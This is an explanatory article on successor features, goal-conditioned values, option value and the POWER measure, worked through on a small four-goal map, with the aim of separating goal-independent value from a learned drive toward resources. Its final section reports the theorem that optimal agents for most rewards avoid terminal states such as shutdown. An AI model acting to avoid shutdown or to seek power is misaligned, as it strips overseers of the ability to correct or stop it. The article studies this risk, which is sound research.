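# Successor features and the goal-independent part of value in agents trained on many goals

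## What does it mean to split an agent's value by goal?

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use numerical rewards to improve how a program, called an agent, makes a series of decisions. Many agents learn to estimate how much reward they can expect from each situation onward. An agent trained on many goals needs an estimate that varies with the goal, because a situation that is excellent for one goal can be useless for another. But some situations are good for nearly every goal, so researchers can ask how much of the agent's knowledge depends on the goal. One well-known method for dividing that knowledge, successor features, separates a forecast of what the agent will encounter from the reward for encountering it.

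The question also matters to AI safety researchers, who are concerned with the part of value that does not depend on the goal. If that part is high wherever the agent has many resources or options, the agent may have learned to pursue resources and options for their own sake.

### States, rewards and value

At every step the agent is in some state, meaning its whole situation at that moment, and it chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and pays a reward, which is a single number and is often zero. The agent's policy is the rule that takes it from states to actions. When the next state depends only on the present state and the action, the problem is a Markov decision process. (Real agents often see only a part of the state. The question about goals already arises for an agent that sees everything, so the simpler case will do.)

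An agent that cared only about the next reward would be hopeless at anything that takes more than one step. The usual target is therefore the return, a sum over all future rewards r in which each further step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two purposes for the discount γ. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task never ends, and it favours earlier rewards. With a discount of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. One can also read the discount as an assumption that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. With a discount of 0.9, it would last about ten steps on average.

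The value function, V(s), is the agent's expected return from state s onward, under either a particular policy or the best one. Reward is what the agent receives immediately in a state, while value also includes the rewards it can expect later. A state that never gives any reward can therefore still have a high value if it leads to states that do.

### A map with four goals

Suppose an agent starts in state S. From S it can move to a hub, H, or to a dead end, D. From H it can move to A, B or C. A, B, C and D are terminal states, meaning that every action the agent takes there leaves it in the same state.

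One of the states A, B, C and D is the goal, and the agent knows which before its first move. The goal distribution, meaning how often each state is the goal, is uniform. The discount is 0.9, and the agent receives a reward of 0.1 for each step it spends in the goal state and nothing in any other state. An agent that reaches its goal keeps collecting this reward for as long as it stays there, unlike in Murphy's textbook, where an agent in an endless state receives no reward. Staying in the goal state forever is worth 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1.

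The value of a state now depends on the goal, so the value function needs a second input. The goal-conditioned value function, V(s,g), is the return the agent can expect from state s when the goal is g. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, pictured it as a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They trained neural networks to approximate the table, because all but the smallest worlds have too many state-goal pairs to list, and because a network can make a sensible estimate for a pair that wasn't in its training data. Such a network is called a universal value function approximator.

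The small map needs no network. These are its values when the agent always makes the best move:

| State | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Goal D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| H | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The easiest way to check the table is to work backwards from the goal. When the goal is A, being in A is worth 1. The agent reaches A one step after H, so H is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. S is one step further back, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. D is worth 0 because no path leads from D to A. When the goal is D, S is worth 0.9 because the agent can reach D from there in one step, and H is worth 0 because no path leads from H to D.

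These are the values under the best policy for each goal, and a worse policy would have lower values. An agent that always went to H and then picked randomly among A, B and C would reach A a third of the time, so its value at S for goal A would be 0.27.

The reward of 0.1 per step is 1 − γ, a scaling that researchers often choose for goal-reaching agents. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) proves that, with this scaling, the value of an action for a goal equals the discounted share of future time that the agent will spend at the goal. *ViSA* (2026) and *PRTS* (2026), which both train agents to reach goal states, rely on the same identity. The numbers in the table can therefore be read as probabilities. If the run has a one-in-ten chance of stopping at every step, 0.81 is the probability that an agent starting from S, with A as its goal, is in A when the run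 stops.

Schaul and colleagues used a different convention in most of their experiments. They gave a reward of 1 for entering the goal and nothing after that. On this map, their rule would raise the value of H for goal A from 0.9 to 1 and the value of S from 0.81 to 0.9, but the best moves would be the same.

The map stays the same here, and only the reward changes from goal to goal. Murphy distinguishes this from multi-task learning, where the way the world responds to actions may also change. Because the map is fixed, the agent could know something about H that holds for every goal.

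One simple way to get at such knowledge is to average V(s,g) along a row, over the goals. This average is the goal-independent term. It depends only on the state, and with the four goals equally likely it is 0.675 for H and 0.25 for D. The goal-specific term is what remains of V(s,g) after removing the overall mean, the state's average and the goal's average. Here, splitting an agent's value by goal means dividing it into these pieces and asking what each one tracks.

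### Means, ends and drives

H gives no reward under any of the four goals. Its value comes entirely from the places it leads to, much as money's value comes from what it can buy.

Philosophers have an old distinction for this, between intrinsic value, which a thing has for its own sake, and extrinsic value, which it derives from something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces it by asking why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the chain reaches something that is good for its own sake, and everything earlier in the chain derives its value from that. Money sits near the start of such a chain. It is good to have because of what it buys, so someone on an island with no shops would have little reason to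 pick it up.

That distinction concerns what is in fact good. For an agent, the question is psychological, or something like it. We want to know what the agent prefers and whether that preference depends on anything further. The philosopher John Stuart Mill is a better guide to this question. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he held that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and that its whole worth lies in what it will buy. Yet people come to want it for itself. He observed that the wish to possess money is often stronger than the wish to spend it, and can keep growing while the desires that money once served fade. He explained this by association. People have satisfied so many wishes with money that they start to desire the money itself. He thought the same of power and fame, except that these also give some immediate pleasure of their own.

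Money starts as a mere means, and for some people it later becomes part of the end, without any change in what it can buy. These two descriptions don't contradict each other because they apply at different times.

In work on artificial agents, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls an action instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve that objective, and convergently instrumental when it helps with a whole range of objectives. Its examples include making money and staying alive in a video game, which helps whether the agent's objective is to finish the game or only to see new things. Likewise, the instrumental value of a state is the value it has because it helps the agent reach the current goal. H has a lot of instrumental value when the goal is A, and none when the goal is D.

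A drive, by contrast, is a standing preference for some kind of state. The agent carries it from one goal to the next, even when the current goal gives no reason for it. An agent whose current task is to collect coins does not have a drive merely because it likes coins, since the task gives it a reason to. When the goal is D on the map, H and A are both worth exactly nothing. If the agent still ranks H above A, it has a preference that its goal does not explain.

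Mill also distinguished desire from habit, and the same distinction applies to trained agents. He wrote that people keep doing out of habit what they first did for a reason, sometimes without noticing. Suppose that H lies to the left of S. An agent for which H was the right choice three times in four might simply have learned to turn left. If we swapped H and D, an agent with that habit would turn left and end up in D, whereas an agent with a drive towards H would go right. So a pointless trip to H is not enough by itself to establish a drive.

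### The claim, and why behaviour may not settle it

Turner and colleagues started from a disagreement over whether capable agents would seek resources and power in pursuit of their objectives. Some researchers expected that they would, while others answered that an artificial agent need not have anything like the human instinct for power. These positions may be compatible, since an agent without that instinct could still gather resources if it worked out that they help. Turner and colleagues also noted that Schaul's group had found regularities across the value functions of different goals, and took this as a hint that some states are valuable for many rewards.

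This leads to the claim under test, that *if much of a trained agent's value does not depend on the goal and rises with resources or options, the agent has acquired a drive towards them*. Testing the "if" part means obtaining the agent's values for many states and goals, separating the goal-independent term, and checking whether it rises with resources or with the number of places the agent can still reach. The other part is an inference from those values to what the agent wants. Mill's miser shows why this matters, since he has no point at which he stops saving, while a person who wants money for a house stops once they have bought it.

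We look inside the agent because its behavior may not show why it goes where it does. An agent that goes to H on its way to A is behaving correctly, but it would behave the same way if it valued H for its own sake. Human behavior has the same ambiguity, since someone who builds up savings or influence may have a plan for them, may just like having them, or both.

On the small map, testing every goal does not reveal whether the agent has a drive. Suppose the agent gets a private bonus of 0.5 for the one step it spends in H, whatever the goal, which is a drive by the definition above. When the goal is A, B or C, going to H is already the correct first move from S, so the bonus does not change what the agent does. When the goal is D, the agent at S compares 0.9 for going to D with 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for going to H, and it goes to D. It therefore makes the correct first move from S for all four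 goals, and an observer cannot tell it from an agent with no bonus. The same holds for any bonus smaller than 1.

If D is moved further away, so that it takes eight steps to reach, going there is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, which is less than the 0.45 available at H. The agent goes to H and gives up its goal for good, while an agent without the bonus still walks to D. The agent's behaviour therefore reveals the drive, but only in a situation that the original tests never included, and a tester who doesn't already suspect the drive has no particular reason to create that situation.

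The agent with the bonus values H at 1.4 when the goal is A, B or C, and at 0.5 when the goal is D, where the correct value is 0. Internal evidence is attractive because anyone who could read the agent's value function would find this discrepancy on the original map, before the agent had done anything wrong. Such evidence is much harder to get from a trained network, where nobody has written down the bonus and the correct values are usually unknown too. A researcher who finds a high value for H must still work out how much of it the goals justify.

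## What do successor features separate?

Successor features grew out of the successor representation, which Dayan proposed in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993). It describes a state by what comes after it, so two rooms that look nothing alike should get similar descriptions if they lead to the same places.

### Counting future visits

Suppose the agent on the map follows one policy whatever its goal is: from S to H, and from H to A. It spends one step in S, one step in H and the rest of its time in A. With a discount of 0.9, the step in S counts as 1, the step in H counts as 0.9, and the endless stay in A counts as 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. These add up to 10, so dividing by 10 turns them into shares of the agent's discounted future: 0.1 for S, 0.09 for H and 0.81 for A. These shares, with zeros for B, C and D, are the successor representation of S under this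 policy. (Many papers skip the division.)

A goal can be written as a list with one number per state, 1 for the goal and 0 for every other state. Multiplying each share by the number for the same state and adding up the results gives the policy's value, which is 0.81 for goal A and 0 for goal B. (The reward at the goal is 0.1 per step rather than 1, but dividing by 10 has already accounted for that.) The best possible value is 0.81 for either goal, so this policy is optimal for A but falls well short for B, which it never visits.

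Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, write the calculation as V = MR, where M holds the discounted visits from every starting state and R is the list of rewards. For a fixed policy, value is therefore linear in reward, so an agent that knows M can calculate the policy's value for any R, including one with rewards in several places. Values for single goals can't be added to do this. S has a value of 0.81 when A is the goal and 0.9 when D is the goal, but it doesn't have a value of 1.71 when both give reward, because the agent can only go to one.

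The agent can learn M before it has seen any reward. Blier and colleagues point out that each entry of M is itself a value, for a reward of 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, so the usual learning methods work and the agent can learn something about M from every move. For example, the shares for H are 0.1 for H and 0.9 for A, and the shares for S are 0.1 for S itself plus 0.9 times the shares for H.

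### From states to features

A robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so counting its visits to single states is not much use. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) count features instead. They describe each step by a short list of numbers, φ, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = φ·w. In one of their test worlds, the features record whether the agent is on an object of the first, second or third class, or at the exit. The weights w give the reward for each of these in the current task.

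Write Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The rest takes three lines:

Q(s,a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

= E[φ₀·w + γφ₁·w + γ²φ₂·w + …]

= E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]·w = ψ(s,a)·w

Here E is the average over everything that might happen. The weights w are the same at every step, so they can be moved outside the sum. This leaves ψ, the successor features, which measure how much of each feature the agent can expect to encounter, with later encounters discounted. If the task changes but the world and the policy stay the same, ψ is still correct, and the agent only has to find the new w. It can do so by choosing the weights that best predict the observed rewards from the features.

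With one feature per state, ψ is the successor representation again. But on the map only A, B, C and D ever give reward, so four features are enough, and Barreto and colleagues observe that there is no point in having more. The successor features of S under the policy that goes to A are then 0.81, 0, 0 and 0. These features leave H out of the forecast, so nobody could tell from them whether the agent likes being in H, and no choice of weights could express the private bonus for visiting H.

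### Trying old policies on a new goal

Suppose the agent has stored the best policies for goals A, B and D, together with their successor features. It now gets a task in which A is worth 0.5, B 0.8, C nothing and D 0.6. It can score all three policies from S without taking a step. The policy for A scores 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405, the policy for B scores 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648, and the policy for D scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the agent heads for B.

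In generalised policy improvement, the agent scores each possible action in every state under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest score. Barreto and colleagues prove that, with exact scores, the resulting behaviour is at least as good as the best of the stored policies. It can also be better than all of them. Suppose the new goal is C, which none of the three policies reaches from S. The policy for D never visits H on its way from S, but it must still specify a move there. Since D can't be reached from H, that move is arbitrary. If it leads to C, going to H and then following the policy for D scores 0.81, so the agent goes to H and from there to C. If it leads to A instead, every action at S scores 0, and the agent may well walk into the dead end.

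A second theorem in the paper limits how much the agent can lose. If the scores are exact and no feature vector is longer than 1, the loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has a policy. For goal C, the limit is 20 × 0.14, or about 2.8. No state on the map is worth more than 1, so the limit is too loose to be useful here. It is useful only for tasks that closely resemble an old one.

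Barreto and colleagues tested the method by running an agent through 250 tasks in a world of four rooms with twelve objects to collect or avoid. They changed the rewards for the objects every 20,000 steps. The agent's average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which had about double the return of an agent that learned each task separately. The researchers also trained a simulated arm to reach four targets, and it got better at reaching eight others that it had never practised. But they used the distances to all twelve targets as features, so they had already supplied everything needed to describe the unpractised tasks.

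### A product, not a sum

Successor features write value as a product, ψ·w, in which ψ contains the effects of dynamics and policy and w contains the reward. The goal-independent term comes from a different kind of split, which writes value as a sum. ψ lists expected amounts, such as 81% of the agent's discounted future spent in A, and these are neither good nor bad until w assigns them a value. ψ is therefore different from the goal-independent term, even though the goal appears in neither.

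We can still calculate the goal-independent term for a fixed policy, because ψ is then the same for every goal. The average of ψ·w over goals is therefore ψ·w̄, where w̄ is the average of the weights. On the map, w̄ is ¼ for each of A, B, C and D. Under the policy that always goes to A, H is worth 0.9 × ¼ = 0.225 and D is worth 0.25.

So with a fixed policy, H is slightly worse than D, whereas with the best policy for each goal, H averaged 0.675 and D averaged 0.25. The order reverses because an agent with a fixed policy ends up in one terminal state whether it starts from H or from D, and that state is the goal a quarter of the time. The agent gets there a step later from H, and it doesn't benefit from H's three possible destinations because it always goes to the same one.

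The average also depends on the mix of goals, but ψ does not. If D is the goal seven times in ten and A, B and C are each the goal once in ten, H drops to 0.09 and D rises to 0.7, even though the policy and the forecast stay the same.

In the extreme case, the weights average to zero and the goal-independent term vanishes. Suppose we toss a coin for each of A, B, C and D to decide whether it pays +1 or −1. Under the policy that goes to A, S is worth either 0.81 or −0.81, so its average value is 0. The same is true of every other state, even though each individual value is far from zero. An agent that chose its policy after seeing the coins would average more than 0 from H. The four-room world comes close to this case. Barreto and colleagues drew the reward for each class of object uniformly between −1 and 1 and fixed the reward for the exit at 1. Under any fixed policy, the objects therefore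 contribute nothing to the average value, which depends only on the expected arrival at the exit.

One can always write the product as a sum, ψ·w = ψ·w̄ + ψ·(w − w̄), and for a fixed policy the first part is the goal-independent term. But computing w̄ requires a goal distribution, which successor features do not specify.

### One forecast for each policy

All of this assumed that the agent keeps to one policy. An agent that is any good at pursuing different goals does not. These are its successor representations from S when it follows the best policy for each goal:

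| Best policy for | S | H | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal B | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal C | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Goal D | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

A single row of this table is enough to identify the goal, because ψ depends on the policy and the policy depends on the goal.

Ma, Ashley and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Successor Features for Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that takes a goal as input and outputs the successor features of a good policy for that goal. They note that only the weights w depend on the goal in the reward, but in their formula for the value, the successor features ψ depend on it too. In a small grid world, their agent reached goals it had never trained on more often than a comparable agent without successor features did.

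Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, separate the two roles of the goal. Their network computes ψ(s,a,z), where z describes the policy's task, and multiplies it by w, which describes the task that the agent is rewarded for. If z is A and w is B, the product is the value of pursuing A when the reward is in B, which is 0 on the map. When z and w are equal, the product is the ordinary goal-conditioned value. The agent can also try several values of z for the same w and keep the best, which is generalised policy improvement again.

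With factors like these, a drive would appear in the weights w. For example, the private bonus of 0.5 for the step in H is an extra 5 at H in the units of the goal list, and it appears in the weights for every goal. Going to A by way of H then scores 0.81 + 0.09 × 5 = 1.26. The bonus raises the average value of H through w. Good planning also raises it, but through ψ, which leads to A when the goal is A and to B when the goal is B. The average might be the same in both cases, but if an agent stored the two factors separately, a researcher could still look for a weight on H that stays the same when the goal changes.

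That would only work if H were among the features and we knew what each weight stood for. A network that learns its features, forecasts and weights together, as the one by Ma and colleagues can, could multiply a feature by ten and divide its weight by ten without changing any value. More complicated changes to the features and weights can also leave every value the same.

In *BeJEPA*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to reach a given posture at a given place. One network predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action, without taking the goal as an input. Another takes the goal as an input and predicts the states the robot will pass through while pursuing it. The value is the product of this second prediction and the goal, so a step that makes the posture worse can still score well if it leads to the right place. In 20-second motion-tracking tests,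 errors in global body position were 61.7% smaller than those of an earlier successor-based controller with the same information about its location. The goal-independent network predicts the physical result of an action, such as moving a joint, and does not estimate how good a state is.

Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *VADAR*, kept the goal out of the policy instead. Their robot arms learn long tasks with several subgoals. A critic estimates the value of every subgoal, but there is only one policy, and it doesn't take the current subgoal as an input. They train it to maximise a weighted sum of the critic's values. Because these values are all for the same policy, their weighted sum is the value of the weighted sum of rewards, as in V = MR, at least while the weights stay constant. In *VADAR* the weights change as the robot completes subgoals. Saxena and colleagues report that this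 method matches or beats policies that do take the subgoal as an input. But the subgoals of a single task are mostly compatible, and one policy could not serve both A and D on the map.

### Learning the features as well

The definition of successor features does not specify how to obtain the features. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes universal successor features as one of the most popular frameworks for zero-shot reinforcement learning. In this setting, an agent explores without rewards and must then act well on a new reward without further training. Several current methods differ mainly in their choice of features.

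*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) proposed the forward-backward representation, a method that learns the features along with the forecasts. It trains two networks. The backward network, B, turns each state-action pair into a vector that describes it as a destination. The forward network, F, maps the agent's current state, an action and a task vector z to another vector. Training adjusts both networks so that F(s,a,z)·B(s′,a′) approximates how much discounted time the agent will spend at the pair (s′,a′) if it follows the policy for z, relative to how common that pair is in the training data. In continuous spaces, the discounted time is given by a successor measure, which assigns an expected time to each region rather than to each single state.

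To use the two networks on a new reward, the agent multiplies each reward it has observed by B for the place where it occurred, and averages the results to get the task vector z. It then always takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z. The task vector appears twice in that formula, once to select the policy and once to score the outcome, as the goal did before.

B is the only part that does not depend on the task, so *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) calls it a task-agnostic basis. But B does not estimate whether a state is a good place to be. Touati and Ollivier think of B as representing the ways to reach a state. For H, it would describe how to get there but not the three places one can go next.

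During training, Touati and Ollivier draw the task vector z from a rescaled Gaussian distribution, and according to *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), task vectors usually lie on a sphere. If every task is as likely as its exact opposite, the average z is zero, and a fixed policy would have a goal-independent term of zero in every state. So if such an agent values some states highly on average over its training tasks, it must be because F changes with z.

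Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, examine the claim in the original paper's title that one representation can serve all rewards. They show that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action, which means nine on the small map, with one action in each terminal state, and infinitely many for a robot. With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted value is always arbitrarily large for some rewards. This is consistent with Touati and Ollivier, who had said that a limited number of dimensions loses information about the reward, and who found about 100 sufficient for navigation. But the claim about "all rewards" holds only in an ideal case.

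Zheng and colleagues also found that training can have difficulty converging, because F depends on the policy and the policy depends on F. They instead learn the forecast for one fixed policy, usually the one that collected the data, and then have the agent choose the best action according to that forecast. Their version did 24% better on average on new rewards across ten simulated control domains.

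In this version the forecast does not depend on the goal. If the fixed policy chooses at random, it reaches A, B and C equally often from H, so going to H from S scores 0.27 for goal A, while going to D scores 0. The agent therefore goes to H, where moving to A scores highest, and collects the full 0.81. It makes the right moves for all four goals. Yet its forecast gives H an average of only 0.225 over the goals, against 0.25 for D. These values describe the random policy, not the agent's own behaviour, so a researcher who averaged them would wrongly conclude that the agent slightly prefers the dead end, when it goes to H for three of the four goals.

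The shortcut can lead the agent to a worse choice. If the reward is 1 in A, −1 in both B and C, and 0.1 in D, going to H scores −0.27, because the random policy would usually pick B or C there. The agent therefore goes to D and gets 0.09, when it could have gotten 0.81 by going to A.

Learned values can also be systematically too high. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in a simple maze, the values predicted by forward-backward networks rose as the training data got smaller and worse, although the resulting policies all earned low returns. If an overestimate of this kind were similar for every goal, it would raise the goal-independent term, and the increase would come from neither a drive nor good planning.

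### When the reward does not fit the features

The formula Q = ψ·w requires the reward to be a weighted sum of the features. Barreto and colleagues remark that this excludes no reward in principle, since the reward itself could be one of the features. But in practice someone has to choose the features before knowing the rewards, so a reward may not fit exactly. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to use the weights that best approximate the reward.

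How well this works depends on what the features leave out. Suppose the features on the map record whether the agent is in D, whether it is in C, and whether it is in *either* A or B. When the goal is A, and A and B are equally common in the data, the best fit gives half the reward to the shared feature, so going to A and going to B both score 0.405. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of B expects 0.405 and gets nothing. If the reward is 1 at A and −1 at B, the best fit is 0 everywhere, and the agent acts as though there were no reward. Learned features have the same problem, and Touati and Ollivier state that their method treats any reward uncorrelated with its learned features as zero.

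A weighted sum of separate features can misrepresent a reward that requires two things at once. For example, a task might give a reward of 1 when the agent has a key and is at the door, and 0 otherwise. With one feature for the key and one for the door, no pair of weights reproduces this reward. If all four combinations are equally common in the data, the closest weights are ⅓ and ⅓, so the fitted reward is ⅔ for having the key at the door and ⅓ for having the key anywhere else. The agent would then value holding the key even when it couldn't get to the door. This fitting error might look like a liking for keys from the outside, and it would show up in the weights, as a real drive would. Adding a third feature for "key and door together" would remove it.

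Some recent work tries to relax the assumption that rewards are linear. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a variant that does not need it but has to work from a discrete set of policies. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) presents an algorithm for general objectives, which need not be sums of rewards. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) keeps the assumption but separates the value from the dynamics as well as from the reward, so that the dynamics can change along with the task. It assumes that the dynamics are linear too, and notes that these assumptions may not hold for robots.

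## How large is the goal-independent term in an agent that makes no mistakes?

Once we choose a goal distribution, which successor features leave open, we can split any table of values into four parts that add back up to the original:

V(s,g) = overall mean + state term + goal term + goal-specific term

The overall mean is the average of the whole table. The state term is a row's average minus the overall mean, so it is the goal-independent term measured from a different zero. The goal term is a column's average minus the overall mean, and it shows how easy a goal is to reach from a typical state. The goal-specific term is whatever remains. (Statisticians know this as a two-way analysis of variance.)

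If all six states and all four goals on the map count equally, the overall mean is 0.418. The state terms follow from the row averages:

| State | Average over goals | State term |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.8325 | +0.415 |
| H | 0.675 | +0.257 |
| D | 0.25 | −0.168 |
| A, B or C | 0.25 | −0.168 |

The goal term is +0.034 for A, B and C. It is −0.101 for D, which the agent can reach from fewer places.

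For H with goal D, the first three parts add up to 0.418 + 0.257 − 0.101 = 0.574. The correct value is 0, so the goal-specific term must be −0.574 to cancel them. In an agent that makes no mistakes, the parts always add up to the correct value, so the high average of H never leads the agent there when the goal is D.

We can measure each part's share of the variance by summing its squared entries over the 24 cells and dividing by the sum of the whole table's squared deviations from its mean. The state term accounts for 28% of the variance, the goal term for 2% and the goal-specific term for 70%.

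It's hard to say whether 28% is a lot. Any function of two inputs splits this way, even a table of random numbers. If we shuffled the 24 values among the cells, the state term would still account for 22% on average, because an average of only four numbers varies a good deal by chance. With 400 goals, a shuffled table would give about 0.2%, and 28% would be striking. On the small map, how the state term varies across states is more informative than its size. It is highest at S and H, the only states where the agent has a choice.

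The shares also depend on which states we count. If we leave out the four terminal states, the state term drops to 7% of the variance and the goal term rises to 37%, although the agent and its values are the same. A share of variance therefore means little unless we also report which states and goals it was computed over and how they were weighted.

### What the average contains

For a given goal, the best value is the highest value that any policy achieves:

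V(s,w) = max over policies π of ψ^π(s)·w

Here π is the policy that ψ belongs to, and w is the goal's list of weights. Each policy's value is linear in w, so its graph is a straight line, or a flat sheet when there are several weights. The best value is the maximum of these graphs, so it is convex, meaning it can bend upwards but never downwards. The best value for a blend of two goals therefore never exceeds the same blend of their best values. For example, if A and B each give half the usual reward, the agent can get at most 0.45 starting from H, because it must pick one of them. The average of the best values for the two separate goals is 0.9, because H is worth 0.9 under each.

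The same reasoning works for a whole distribution of goals. Choose any single policy and make the agent keep to it for every goal. For each goal, the best policy for that goal does at least as well. The average of the best values is therefore at least the average value of the single policy, which is ψ^π(s)·w̄, where w̄ is the average of the goal weights. Since this holds for every single policy, it also holds for the one that is best for the average goal. (This is a case of Jensen's inequality.)

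The difference between the two is the option value, the gain from choosing a policy after learning the goal.

| State | Best single policy | Option value | Average over goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.225 | 0.6075 | 0.8325 |
| H | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| D | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the first column, D is slightly ahead of H, as it was for the agent with a fixed policy. From S, the best single policy goes straight to D because D is closest. The agent has no choices to make at D, so the option value there is 0. H's overall lead comes entirely from option value, which can be calculated without assuming any preference for being in H.

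Option value is sometimes the entire goal-independent term. Suppose a separate coin toss sets the reward at each terminal state to +1 or −1. Any one policy, followed regardless of the tosses, averages 0. But an agent at H that sees the results before choosing gets −1 only if A, B and C all came up −1, which happens one time in eight, so it averages 0.9 × (⅞ − ⅛) = 0.675. Option value is also the entire term for a perfect agent whose training tasks average to zero, as they can with forward-backward representations.

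Option value can't be negative, because an agent that learns the goal can always ignore it. Tarsney (2025) gives a similar argument about information in general in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He relates it to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility, because the agent could always act as it would have without the information.

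Some agents have to act before they know the goal. Turner's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a game in which a human tells an AI its objective only after some time has passed. Until then, the AI does best to maximise its expected performance over the objectives it considers plausible. Suppose the agent on the map learns its goal after the first move. Going to H is then worth 0.9 × 0.675 = 0.6075 and going to D is worth 0.225, so it should go to H. This agent should maximise the goal-independent term. An agent that knows its goal from the start should ignore the average and take the move with the highest value for that goal.

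Resources can raise the average in the same way. Suppose the agent at H has enough fuel to drive back to S and on to D. H is then worth 0.81 when the goal is D, and its value for the other three goals doesn't change, so its average rises from 0.675 to 0.8775. A perfect agent's goal-independent term therefore rises with fuel even though the agent doesn't value fuel for its own sake.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues built their formal measure of power on this average. They start from a view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they take the best value of a state for a reward as the ability to achieve that goal. The plain average has two drawbacks for their purpose. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer influence, and it can grow without limit as the discount approaches 1. They therefore define

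POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

where V(s) is the best value for a reward function R, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. Written as a maximum over policies, this becomes

POWER(s) = E[max over f of (1 − γ)/γ × (f − e)·r]

In this version, f is the list of discounted visits to each state under some policy, which is the successor representation before we divide by the total, and r is the list of rewards. Subtracting e removes the agent's current visit.

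With a reward of 1 per step in the goal, the POWER of H on the map is 0.75, which is the probability that the goal is one of the three states H leads to. The POWER of D is 0.25, and the POWER of S is 0.925.

Turner and colleagues mostly illustrate POWER with a different distribution, in which each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A terminal state then has a POWER of ½, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move to a neighbour and stay there has a POWER of ⅔, the average of the larger of two draws. If the agent can visit the neighbour but must leave it immediately, the original state's POWER is about 0.59 with a discount of 0.9.

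With n places to settle, all one step away, the largest draw averages n/(n + 1). H has three such places, so its POWER is again 0.75. With 99 places it would be 0.99, so the first few options add most of the POWER.

Empowerment is an older measure from information theory. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of states that the agent can reach in a given number of steps. S leads to two states after one step and four after two, while H leads to three in both cases. So H has more empowerment than S over one step and less over two. Turner and colleagues object that this choice of horizon is arbitrary. POWER instead uses the agent's own discount, γ, though the order of S and H still depends on it. When the four goals are equally likely, S has a POWER of 0.25 + 0.75γ and H has a POWER of 0.75, so S has less than H when γ is below ⅔.

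#### The symmetry result

The figures so far all depend on a particular distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues also shuffled the rewards among the states to obtain a result that holds for any distribution.

A future is worth choosing from a state if it is the single best one for at least one reward function. Suppose that swapping the names of some states turns every future worth choosing from state X into one available from state Y. Apart from the names, Y then offers everything X does, and possibly more. The theorem is that if we shuffle the rewards in any distribution among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting distributions give Y more POWER than X as give X more POWER than Y. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that Y can't lose. The theorem holds because, for each distribution in which X has more POWER, swapping the names produces a different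 one in which Y has more.

A version of the theorem for a discount of 1 applies to H and D, and it compares only the places where the agent can settle for good. Suppose that A, B, C and D give rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. D has more POWER than H only if D gives the reward of 4, which happens in 6 of the 24 possible orders. H has more POWER in the other 18. The theorem alone would have guaranteed only that H has more POWER in at least as many orders as D does.

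This result matters in discussions of AI safety because researchers often represent shutdown as a terminal state. Turner and colleagues show that for most rewards, in this sense of "most", an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid any particular terminal state if it can settle in enough other places. Their example is Pac-Man, with the usual score replaced by arbitrary rewards for different configurations of the game. Most of these rewards don't resemble the original score, yet for most of them the best policy avoids running into the nearest ghost.

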